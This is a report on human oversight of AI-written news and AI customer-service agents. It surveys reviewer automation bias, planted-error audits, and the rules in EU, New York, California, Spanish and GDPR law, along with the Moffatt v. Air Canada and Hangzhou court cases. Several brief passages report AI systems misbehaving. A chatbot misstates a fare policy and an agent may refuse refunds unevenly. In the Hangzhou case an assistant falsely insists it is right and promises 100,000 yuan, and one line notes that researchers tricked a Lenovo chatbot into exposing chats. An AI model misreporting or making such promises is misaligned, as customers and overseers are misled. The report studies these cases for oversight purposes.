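The result in the last row is barely better than using the editor alone. An editor who relaxes because a model has already approved the draft can cancel out the benefit of the extra check. In this example, adding the model checker makes the final result worse if the editor's catch rate falls below 25%.

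The editor's catch rate can fall even if she reads just as carefully. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are obvious, such as links to pages that don't exist, and 40 are subtle, such as an opinion presented as fact. The editor catches 90% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. If the model checker removes all 60 obvious errors, she sees only the subtle ones, catching 16 and missing 24. That leaves 2.4% of the drafts wrong, twice the rate the simple formula gives.

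A second layer is therefore more useful if it finds errors the other layer would miss. An ordinary program can check whether every quotation in a draft appears word for word in the source, which a tired editor may not do. The editor can then spend her time on attribution, missing context and whether the story is fair. Vold similarly prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules are enough. Asking a second copy of the same model to look for errors is probably less useful, since models tend to repeat their mistakes.

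Warnings like those from Mediahuis's fact-checking agent can save an editor time, but if she reads only the flagged sentences, she will miss every error the agent missed. As a precaution, the publisher can have her check the draft against the source before she sees the warnings.

### What makes review effective

Giving reviewers the source helps only if they open it. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, an official at the public broadcaster Czech Television said it is easy to leave the passages that an AI tool cites unopened. She was also sceptical about how the EU's exemption for human-reviewed text would work in practice.

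People who support human review can also fail to do it. VietNamNet's *Nhà báo kỳ cựu bị đình chỉ vì rơi vào ảo giác* reports that a senior Mediahuis journalist who had often urged colleagues to keep human oversight published AI-generated quotations without checking them. Review software could make skipping this check harder by showing each quotation beside the matching source passage and blocking publication until the editor has confirmed every one. For refunds, the approval screen should show the order, the amount and the relevant rule as well as the agent's explanation of why the customer qualifies.

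Reviewers also need enough time. The Indian news site Scroll limits how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review, because the work was tiring them. Its head of AI product told the Reuters Institute that staff had to go through such material with a "fine-tooth comb", although they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing it. A former manager at the Finnish broadcaster YLE worried that responsibility for overseeing AI falls on middle managers who are already overloaded.

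A publisher can set a daily limit on drafts per editor by timing a few careful checks. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and an editor has three hours a day for reviewing, she can handle 15 drafts. If the agent produces 40, she has four and a half minutes for each. The publisher then has to add editors, produce fewer drafts or openly accept that some will go out unchecked. Telling reviewers to slow down may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts earlier experiments in which neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped them find rare targets.

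A reviewer must also be free to stop a release. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. This result shows how reviewers without a real choice see their role, not how many errors they miss. Still, a company that wants its staff to take responsibility for refunds should let them refuse one without a manager's permission and shouldn't judge them by how many they approve.

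A manager can check whether review is working by adding known mistakes to the review queue, such as a changed quotation or a £400 refund for a £40 kettle, and counting how many the reviewer stops. The software must block every planted error from release, even if the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer catches 35 out of 50, her true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%. The manager can then use the measured rate in the cost rule instead of a guess.

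The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because absurd mistakes would make the reviewer look better than she is. Planting errors too often would have the same effect, since people find common targets more easily than rare ones.

Planted errors may improve review as well as measure it. Of the seven methods in those earlier search experiments, only one helped people find more rare targets. It gave them short bursts in which targets were common and told them after each answer whether they were right. It also produced more false alarms, which in a newsroom would mean holding up good stories. Feedback was also part of what made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong advice. A short practice round at the start of a shift, with immediate answers, may therefore work better than occasional planted errors without feedback.

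Some faults don't show up when reviewers check one output at a time. The BBC's head of responsible AI gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation system that uses male pronouns more often than female ones, a pattern that is visible across 10,000 texts but not in one. The head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens recommends looking for patterns across many texts as well as checking individual ones, and expects this broader review to become more necessary as newsrooms rely more on AI.

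At a service desk, an employee who reviews an AI agent's refund refusals one at a time may find each one reasonable, even if the agent refuses customers who write in broken English twice as often as others with the same problem. Each refusal may cite a genuine rule, so a manager would find the pattern only by comparing similar cases.

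## What rules require review before AI-made news is published?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the news bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 requires a publisher to have a person review AI-written news before it appears. Both mainly require labels. Publishers are pushed to review more by libel law, since an article nobody checked can cost them money, and by the promises they make to their staff and readers.

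### Review as a way out of labelling

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system professionally. A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced or altered it. Outside law enforcement, a publisher is exempt only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

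Article 50(4) therefore doesn't require review, but it lets a publisher leave the label off an AI-written article that someone has reviewed. A publisher can release 50 unread articles a day and still comply, provided each one carries a label. AI may still have written an article that has no label, but someone should have checked it.

Labels are easy to add, but they may make readers trust an article less. Straight Arrow News' *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* cites a Gallup survey in which more than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if the outlet disclosed that AI had helped write the article. Only 7% said they would trust it more. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, reviewing 50 articles a day to keep the label off them takes ten hours of editors' time. Publishers therefore have a reason to review their articles, but also a reason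 to claim falsely that they did, since that saves the editors' time.

The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on these rules less than two weeks before they took effect. It interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, the courts, health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate. Local matters count too. One of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, so the story about the swimming pool would qualify.

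Articles behind a paywall count as published, but a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it does not. The labelling rule therefore doesn't cover the kind of answers the EBU tested, and it probably doesn't cover a shop's private replies to its customers either.

### What counts as review

The Commission says human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text, and they must at least check its facts. It says editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as an unreliable source, and uses that power in practice.

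A publisher can't avoid labeling AI-generated articles just by correcting the spelling, having a written policy, running an automated check, or getting approval from someone who hasn't engaged with the content. In one example from the guidelines, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles, and a human editor then gives them a superficial grammar check. The publisher must label those articles. An AI checker may well improve a newsroom's accuracy, but it doesn't help the newsroom qualify for the exemption from labeling.

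The Commission treats any substantive AI change after approval as cancelling the exemption. If an editor approves the pool story at noon and an agent rewrites it at two o'clock to include a councillor's reaction, the publisher has to label the story or have someone review the new version. Newsrooms could easily overlook this when they use AI to shorten or translate approved articles.

The second condition, editorial responsibility, requires a party such as an editor, an editorial board or the publishing company to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants that party's identity and contact details to be public and easy to find, for example in a website's legal notice. A site like We News, where reporters' message to the contact address bounced, would have trouble showing that it does this.

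These guidelines are the Commission's first interpretation of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret it differently. The guidelines assess the review process rather than its result, so an editor who checks every fact but misses a misattributed opinion has still reviewed the article. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even conscientious people miss a good deal.

### Can a regulator tell whether anyone reviewed it?

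The EU has produced a code of practice to help publishers show that an editor checked an article, because a regulator can't tell this from the article itself. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that signatories commit to having suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility.

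Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026) adds that the code encourages publishers and other deployers to document their compliance, train staff and set up a way to deal with missing or incorrect labels. Publishers that don't sign the code must show by other means that they comply. The Commission expects them to compare their own measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

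Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the Commission approved the code as adequate on 8 July 2026 but said that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Regulators can still examine what a newsroom does in practice, even if it has signed the code.

A useful record would show who read the text, which sources they opened, what they corrected and which version they approved. The version matters because a later change by an agent can cancel the exemption. Even a complete record can't prove that an editor read the text, since she can open the sources and tick every box without reading anything. Corrections are probably the best evidence. If an editor has approved 2,000 AI drafts without changing a word, either the agent is remarkably good or she isn't reading the drafts. A publisher could also plant errors in its review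 queue and show a regulator how many its editors catch, but the guidelines don't call for this.

The Commission also lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes and standards to qualify for the exemption, but many of those processes depend on the draft coming from a reporter who knows the story. The guidelines rule out cursory approval, so a newsroom that relies on quick checks would have to change its process for an agent's drafts. It isn't clear who would notice if it didn't. An official at Czech Television has expressed doubts about how the exemption will work.

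A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so a site with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. Checking 50 articles a day at €30 an hour would cost that site about €110,000 a year. A dishonest publisher that wants neither labels nor reviews might risk one fine, especially if it thinks a regulator is unlikely to investigate. But anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities, and a former employee would know whether the reviews took place.

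### How New York's bill lost its review requirement

New York's legislature started with a much stricter bill. As introduced in August 2025, the New York State Assembly's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in news act* (2025) would have required a human worker to review any news content that generative AI created "in whole or in material part" before it was published. The worker would have needed the authority to approve, deny or modify what the system proposed. The bill didn't define a proper review, so a cursory look by such a worker might have satisfied it.

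Besides requiring review, the bill would have barred publishers from using generative AI to dismiss staff, cut their hours or take over their existing duties. Employers would also have had to tell staff which AI tools were in use, and get a journalist's consent before training an AI system on their work.

All of this was cut as the bill moved through the legislature. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) shows that the first amended version still had sections on oversight and workplace protections, while the second had only a labelling requirement and provisions to enforce it. Manfredi's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (2026) reported that the bill also contained safeguards to protect journalists, but the final text has none. The bill passed both chambers with bipartisan support.

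| Rule | Must a person review the text first? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(4) | No | Yes, unless a person reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |
| New York bill as introduced | Yes | Yes, unless it is eligible for copyright |
| New York bill as passed | No | Yes, unless it is eligible for copyright |

The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires the label to appear at the top of any news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. The state attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill doesn't define an offence, so a site with 50 unlabelled articles could owe $246,000 if each article counted separately, or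 $1,000 if a court treated them as a single violation.

The copyright exemption may matter more than the penalties. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* calls it significant. It could encourage New York publishers to rewrite AI drafts rather than check them, because US copyright protects only what a human author creates. An editor who checks every fact in a draft but changes nothing has added no authorship, so the label stays. A heavily rewritten draft could well qualify for copyright and need no label, even if nobody checked its facts. EU publishers, by contrast, can avoid the label by checking the draft.

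#### The unions' case and the free speech objections

Several unions, including the NewsGuild and the Writers Guild of America East, supported the bill. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, argues that newsrooms need a legal rule because their own AI guidelines are unenforceable and managers can change them whenever they like. He said in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that language models can't distinguish fact from fiction and struggle with ethical duties such as protecting a source's privacy.

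Schleuss is right that a voluntary policy is weak protection, but his argument fits the original bill better than the version that passed. The final version would require a newsroom to label AI-made news without requiring it to follow its own review policy.

Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the bill forces news organisations to publish a message chosen by the government. The First Amendment protects editorial speech more strongly than advertising, so a law that makes advertisers label synthetic performers is a poor precedent for it. Rottman also fears that officials could use court orders to censor the press. The free speech group FIRE warns that the bill encourages courts and the attorney general to police how newsrooms use technology.

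A publisher could comply with a court order by adding a label instead of removing the article. The attorney general's power to issue subpoenas seems more troubling. Officials trying to find out how much of an article AI wrote might demand drafts and records from a newsroom that is investigating them. The original review requirement would arguably have been even harder to defend in court, because it regulated how newsrooms edit as well as what they disclose.

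Diane Kennedy, the president of the New York News Publishers Association, complains that the bill would give an accurate AI-written story a label suggesting that it lacks credibility. The complaint is fair for stories that an editor has checked, because readers could not tell them from AI stories that nobody read before publication.

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, asks how much AI help makes an article "substantially" AI-created. If an agent drafts 600 words and a reporter rewrites half of them, the bill gives publishers and courts no way to decide whether the article meets that standard.

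Two days after state senator Patricia Fahy introduced the bill, the website National Today reported in an AI-generated story that it had become law, months before the legislature voted on it. A label would only have told readers that AI wrote the story, whereas a reviewer who checked the bill's status could have stopped its publication.

#### Governor Hochul's decision

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act, which would take effect 60 days after becoming law. In November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required operators of generative AI platforms to show users a warning that answers may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that the vetoed bill's sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers.

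Hochul objected that the warning would have applied to all generative AI, including artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, and might have violated free speech protections. The FAIR News Act applies only to news media, but its definition includes entertainment programming, so part of her objection could still apply. She has also signed a law requiring labels for AI-generated performers in advertisements, which makes it hard to predict what she will do.

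### Libel law and press councils

Libel law gives publishers a more direct reason to review AI-written news. A publisher is generally legally responsible for the defamatory statements it publishes, including those written by AI. Someone falsely accused in an article can still sue even if the article is labelled as AI-generated.

Whether review affects the outcome of a defamation claim depends on the country and the claimant. In the United States, a private person usually has to show at least that the publisher was negligent. Publishing a crime report that nobody has read looks negligent, particularly if the publisher knew that its agent sometimes invents facts. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A publisher could argue that it didn't know a statement was false because nobody there had read it, but a court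 might still find it reckless to let an agent make accusations unsupervised.

English law is stricter, because a claimant doesn't normally have to prove that the publisher was at fault. One defence protects a publisher that reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. An editor who checked the story and asked the accused man for comment can explain why she believed that. A company whose agent published the story overnight would find it much harder to explain who held that belief and why it was reasonable.

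In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), one of the best-known court decisions on AI and defamation, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, noting that the company had warned users about errors and that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The same reasoning is less likely to protect a news publisher, because a newspaper presents its articles to the public as fact, while ChatGPT gave its answer to one sceptical user.

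Press councils can act even when nobody has a legal claim. Norway's council censured Nettavisen over a quotation that an AI tool had invented. A made-up quotation can breach press ethics even if it harms nobody's reputation. Press councils usually can't impose fines, so the main penalty is embarrassment. That may matter to an established newspaper, but probably not to an anonymous site that doesn't belong to a press council.

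### Contracts and newsroom policies

A union contract can require the human review that EU and New York lawmakers left out. If a publisher agrees to human oversight of AI-generated news and then releases an unreviewed summary, the union can usually file a grievance and take the case to arbitration. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative considers such contracts newsrooms' strongest AI safeguards. But they apply only where journalists have a union, so they don't cover a newsroom made up of AI agents.

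Publishers without such a contract set their own rules. Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The Guardian had released AI guidelines by the summer of 2023, and many others have followed. A policy is more useful to readers if it specifies what may go out without review. The publishers described earlier differ widely on this, which affects whether they would need a label under the EU rule. As Garina explains, the AI Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the Act applies to all five.

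| Publisher | What it releases without prior review | Would the EU rule require a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Mediahuis (trial) | Nothing. A person reads and publishes each story | No, if that person checks the facts |
| The Plain Dealer | Nothing. Staff review each AI-drafted article | No, if staff check the facts, but it labels the articles anyway |
| VG | No AI-suggested headlines or other details. A journalist checks them | No, if the check covers substance as well as style |
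| RuntimeWire | Stories that meet rules its founder set in advance | Yes |
| Redazione Zero | Everything on permitted subjects | Yes |

Redazione Zero fairly clearly meets at most one of the two conditions, because Salmeri accepts responsibility for the stories but only AI models check them before publication. The site's ban on crime and court reporting lowers its risk of a libel claim but doesn't affect its duty to label its stories.

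RuntimeWire's six-minute story about rogue agents at OpenAI is harder to classify. Merket approved it himself, and his decision to run it was a judgement about substance. But if the agents did all the fact-checking, his approval probably wouldn't meet the Commission's standard.

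## When must a customer be able to reach a person?

From 1 January 2027, California will require large companies to let customers ask for a person. Large companies in Spain have until late December 2026 to meet a similar duty. None of the laws and proposals below requires a person to approve a chatbot's answer before the customer reads it. European data protection law comes closest, because it restricts some serious decisions made without human involvement.

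A right to reach a person can't replace prior review. A customer who is wrongly told she is too late to return her kettle will ask for a person only if she doubts the answer. The right mainly helps customers who can see that the agent is failing them. Most customers in Gartner's survey called access to a person essential, and that is mostly what the new laws provide.

### California's AB 1609

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States. A business of that size has four main duties:

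- It must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every channel that it uses for customer service. A spoken request, a typed command or a menu option is enough.
- It must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or else give her a specific appointment within one business day.
- Once she has reached an employee, it must make a good-faith effort to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and all her waiting to an hour.
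- It must not present a chatbot as human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

The right to ask for a person applies only during business hours, so a company can still offer customers only a chatbot at night. The 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, and telecoms and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules.

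A company meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance. If it employs enough staff for a normal Monday and a customer waits 40 minutes on an unusually busy one, it has probably not broken the law. It could also offer every customer a next-day appointment instead of connecting anyone immediately, because the law allows either option.

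Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each customer left waiting counts as a separate violation. If so, a company that left 1,000 customers waiting could owe almost $10 million, but if a court treated the whole episode as one violation, the company would owe at most $5,000. The National Law Review notes that consumers may still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them base a claim on a breach of another statute. They would have to show that they lost money or property, which is hard for someone who lost only time.

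### From five minutes to fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur wrote the bill after spending four hours on hold with a pharmacy during the pandemic while trying to get his mother's medication, according to ABC 10's *California Bill Proposes a 5-Minute Limit on Customer Service Hold Times* (2026). He eventually drove to the pharmacy, still on the call. The enacted law lets pharmacies satisfy the 15-minute rule by calling back within one business hour.

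Zbur's limits became much looser as the bill moved through the legislature.

| | March 2026 version | April 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, with a good-faith effort | 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, with a good-faith effort |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour, with a good-faith effort | 1 hour, with a good-faith effort |
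| Phone service | Required even of online platforms, according to opponents | Customers could choose text, email or phone | Not required of a company that has no phone service on 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 |

Under the phone exemption, a company that closes its phone line before the end of 2026 won't have to reopen it, as long as customers can reach a person promptly in some other way.

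#### The case for the law

The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call centre staff, sponsored the bill. The union argued that automated systems trap people in loops of scripted replies, and that someone who can't get through may lose access to medicine, work or basic services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey in which 85% of respondents said they usually needed a human to solve their problem, while only 35% said chatbots solved problems effectively. Many respondents were probably thinking of older, rule-based chatbots, which weakens the survey as evidence about AI agents but not as evidence that customers need a way to reach a person.

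The union also wanted to protect its members' jobs. AB 1609 does this only indirectly, since a company needs some staff to take the calls but may dismiss the rest.

#### The Chamber's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter of 15 June, argued that fixed time limits push staff to hurry, which causes errors and makes it harder to put a fraud victim ahead of someone with a routine question. It also warned that companies might have to staff for their busiest hour all year round.

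Offering appointments resolves much of the second objection. If 600 customers ask for a person in an hour and the staff can handle 240, the company can book the other 360 for the next business day. The first objection is more persuasive. Reviewers under time pressure tend to miss mistakes. An employee facing a time limit, for example, may approve a refund without opening the order.

The Chamber won several changes after that letter. The final text defines a customer's residence by the address on the account, as the Chamber had asked, and lists power cuts and computer failures among the excuses for delay. But lawmakers refused to let companies require customers to try the chatbot first, so a customer can ask for a person in her opening message.

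The Chamber also asked whether the 15-minute rule would be satisfied by connecting a customer to any employee, or whether the employee had to be able to solve the problem. The enacted text defines a customer service agent as a person who provides direct service or support for the business, and doesn't require the agent to have any particular authority. A company could therefore comply by transferring the kettle customer to someone who can only repeat the returns policy.

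Internet Works, a trade group for online companies, argued that the bill would lead companies to offer static help pages instead of chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes its argument that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger expensive duties towards all of them. The enacted version removes most of the incentive to avoid chatbots, because the duty to provide a person depends on a company's revenue, not on whether it has a chatbot. This version also excludes free services that offer a paid upgrade.

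#### Reason's objection

In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the five-minute version of the bill. It noted that the bill didn't make companies record their response times, so the state would have to prove repeated delays from customers' complaints alone. The enacted law doesn't require this either. A prosecutor can demand whatever records exist, but a company that never measured its waiting times has little to hand over.

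Reason proposed judging companies by whether they solve customers' problems, with or without a person involved. That is a better standard in principle, since a customer who has received a refund doesn't need to talk to anyone. But regulators would have to decide what counts as solved, and companies can raise their resolution rates just by counting differently. Waiting time is a cruder measure, but it's much harder to manipulate.

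### Food delivery and New York City

California already had a narrower rule for food delivery apps, AB 578, which was enacted on 6 October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025). It requires the platforms to make a person available when their automated system can't resolve a customer's problem, and to refund orders that never arrive. The law lets a chatbot respond first, as the Chamber wanted for everyone else.

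New York City proposed a stricter rule on 20 October 2026. It would cover phone menus as well as AI agents, and no published summary mentions a revenue threshold like the one in AB 1609. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that Samuel Levine, who heads the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, accused companies of using technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and said he feared that AI would make this worse.

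Under rules proposed in New York City, a business would have to tell customers at the outset that they were dealing with an automated system and let them reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button, without having to explain why. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could instead tell them how to get human help, for example by leaving a message and receiving a reply by a stated time. According to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, the city would presume that a business without these options was acting deceptively and unconscionably unless the business proved otherwise.

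Unlike AB 1609, the proposal also covers wrong answers. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), a business that claims to offer customer service could not "repeatedly and unreasonably" give customers irrelevant or erroneous information. A company could still send every answer without prior review, but it would risk breaking the rule if it knew that its agent kept misstating the returns policy and did nothing.

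#### Three years of records

Businesses would have to keep machine-readable records of these conversations, along with their contracts for the system, for at least three years. This would fill the gap that Reason found in California's bill, because an inspector could see when a customer asked for a person and how long she waited. A company could also search the records for repeated errors, for example by finding every conversation in which the agent promised 60 days for returns.

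Storing three years of conversations also creates a privacy risk. The California Assembly committee described how researchers tricked a chatbot at computer maker Lenovo into giving them access to live chats, and potentially to past ones. A company that must keep transcripts should store them where its AI agent can't read them.

Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) lists the fines as $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for a third or later violation within two years of an earlier penalty. Businesses might also have to compensate customers. Infobae reports that airlines and national banks would be exempt because they fall under federal jurisdiction, but the National Law Review treats the exemption for banks as unsettled.

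Steven Fulop, who leads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. That is a fair question about the ban on erroneous information, but an inspector can check for a transfer button without answering it. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that reaching an employee will help much if the employee has to follow a script or lacks the power to act. This is probably the best argument against relying on a right to a handoff, because a customer who needs a refund gains nothing by reaching an employee who can't issue one.

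The rule had not taken effect by late November 2026. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a briefing published that month by the law firm WilmerHale, describes it as a proposal. Lawyers' summaries give different dates for the public hearing, 19 November in the National Law Review and 18 December in Legal 500.

### Contact rights in Europe

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must give customers a postal address, a phone number and an email address before they buy, but a phone number doesn't guarantee that a person will answer. The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online marketplaces, social networks and other intermediaries to let users contact them by means that don't rely solely on automated tools.

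Since 19 June 2026, EU law has let customers demand human help when a company sells them a financial service, such as a loan, at a distance using online tools like chatbots. They can do so before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. EU law gives no equivalent right to someone buying household goods, such as a kettle.

Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025, which covers companies with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in annual turnover, as well as suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. These companies may not rely only on automated systems, and they must answer 95% of requests to speak to a person within three minutes on average. Inspectors can check that number, whereas California's good-faith test gives them none. The law took effect in December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt, so there is no record yet of how well they comply.

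The EU may later adopt a broader right. The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 and, while preparing it, asked whether customers should be able to reach a person when a business uses bots to handle enquiries. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to any proposal before it created a duty, and that usually takes years.

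#### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions, not conversations. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

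An answer about delivery times isn't a decision of this kind, and refusing a £40 refund probably isn't serious enough. Refusing a large insurance claim or closing someone's only bank account may well be. A bank that wants an agent to close accounts has two main choices. It can have a person take part in each decision before it is made, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or it can rely on an exception and offer human intervention afterwards.

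The first choice amounts to prior review, which can't be cursory. Under European data protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data. The AI Act's exemption for reviewed news articles similarly excludes superficial checks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. It ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing an automated credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, a bank can't escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every account closure its AI agent recommends.

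National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* describes rules that let a person request meaningful human review after an adverse decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. A company that refuses must justify the refusal with specific evidence. The underlying law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

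### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may be able to recover the loss from the company, even if no law required anyone to check the answer. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that if he had already travelled, he could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

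Moffatt also spoke by phone to an employee, who estimated the reduced fare at about $380 (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). The call evidently didn't correct the chatbot's mistake. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and a separate return ticket for $845.38. He applied for the reduced rate within days, but Air Canada refused. After he sent a screenshot of the chatbot conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but Air Canada still didn't pay him the difference.

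#### The airline's defence

Moffatt claimed $880. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information provided by one of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

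Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline tried to rely on its contract too, but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part.

#### Negligent misrepresentation

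Moffatt won on the basis of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Rivers went through what a claimant has to prove:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a business dealing with its customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue.
3. Air Canada was negligent, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure that its chatbot was accurate.
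4. Moffatt relied on the statement, and it was reasonable for him to do so.
5. His reliance cost him money, since he paid the full fare.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare.

The decision requires companies to take reasonable care, but not to check each answer beforehand. A company could try to show such care with good tests, approved wording and quick corrections. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case leaves open how much care is enough. A right to be transferred to a person wouldn't have helped Moffatt, since the chatbot's answer gave him no reason to ask for one and the person he did speak to didn't correct the error.

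The ruling also has little legal weight, because the tribunal handles minor claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. But its reasoning isn't specific to AI. The result would very likely have been the same if an employee had typed the same wrong sentence on the website.

### When does a chatbot's promise bind the company?

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal awarded damages for a chatbot's careless statement about an existing policy. It didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract, so the case doesn't establish that a company must honour whatever its chatbot promises, though it is often cited as proof of that.

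Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, anything a trader says or writes about a service becomes a term of the contract if the customer takes it into account when deciding to buy, subject to some qualifications. The rule also covers statements made on the trader's behalf, probably including those made by its AI agent. If a gym's agent tells someone she can cancel at any time and she joins for that reason, the gym will struggle to hold her to a 12-month contract.

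A Chinese court has since rejected a claim based on a chatbot's promise. In a case reported in January 2026, a man surnamed Liang asked a general AI assistant about a university, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he challenged this, the assistant answered that the information was right and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration of its own, and that the promise didn't express the developer's intention. It also found that the developer had taken reasonable care, such as by warning users about errors, and that Liang hadn't shown actual loss.

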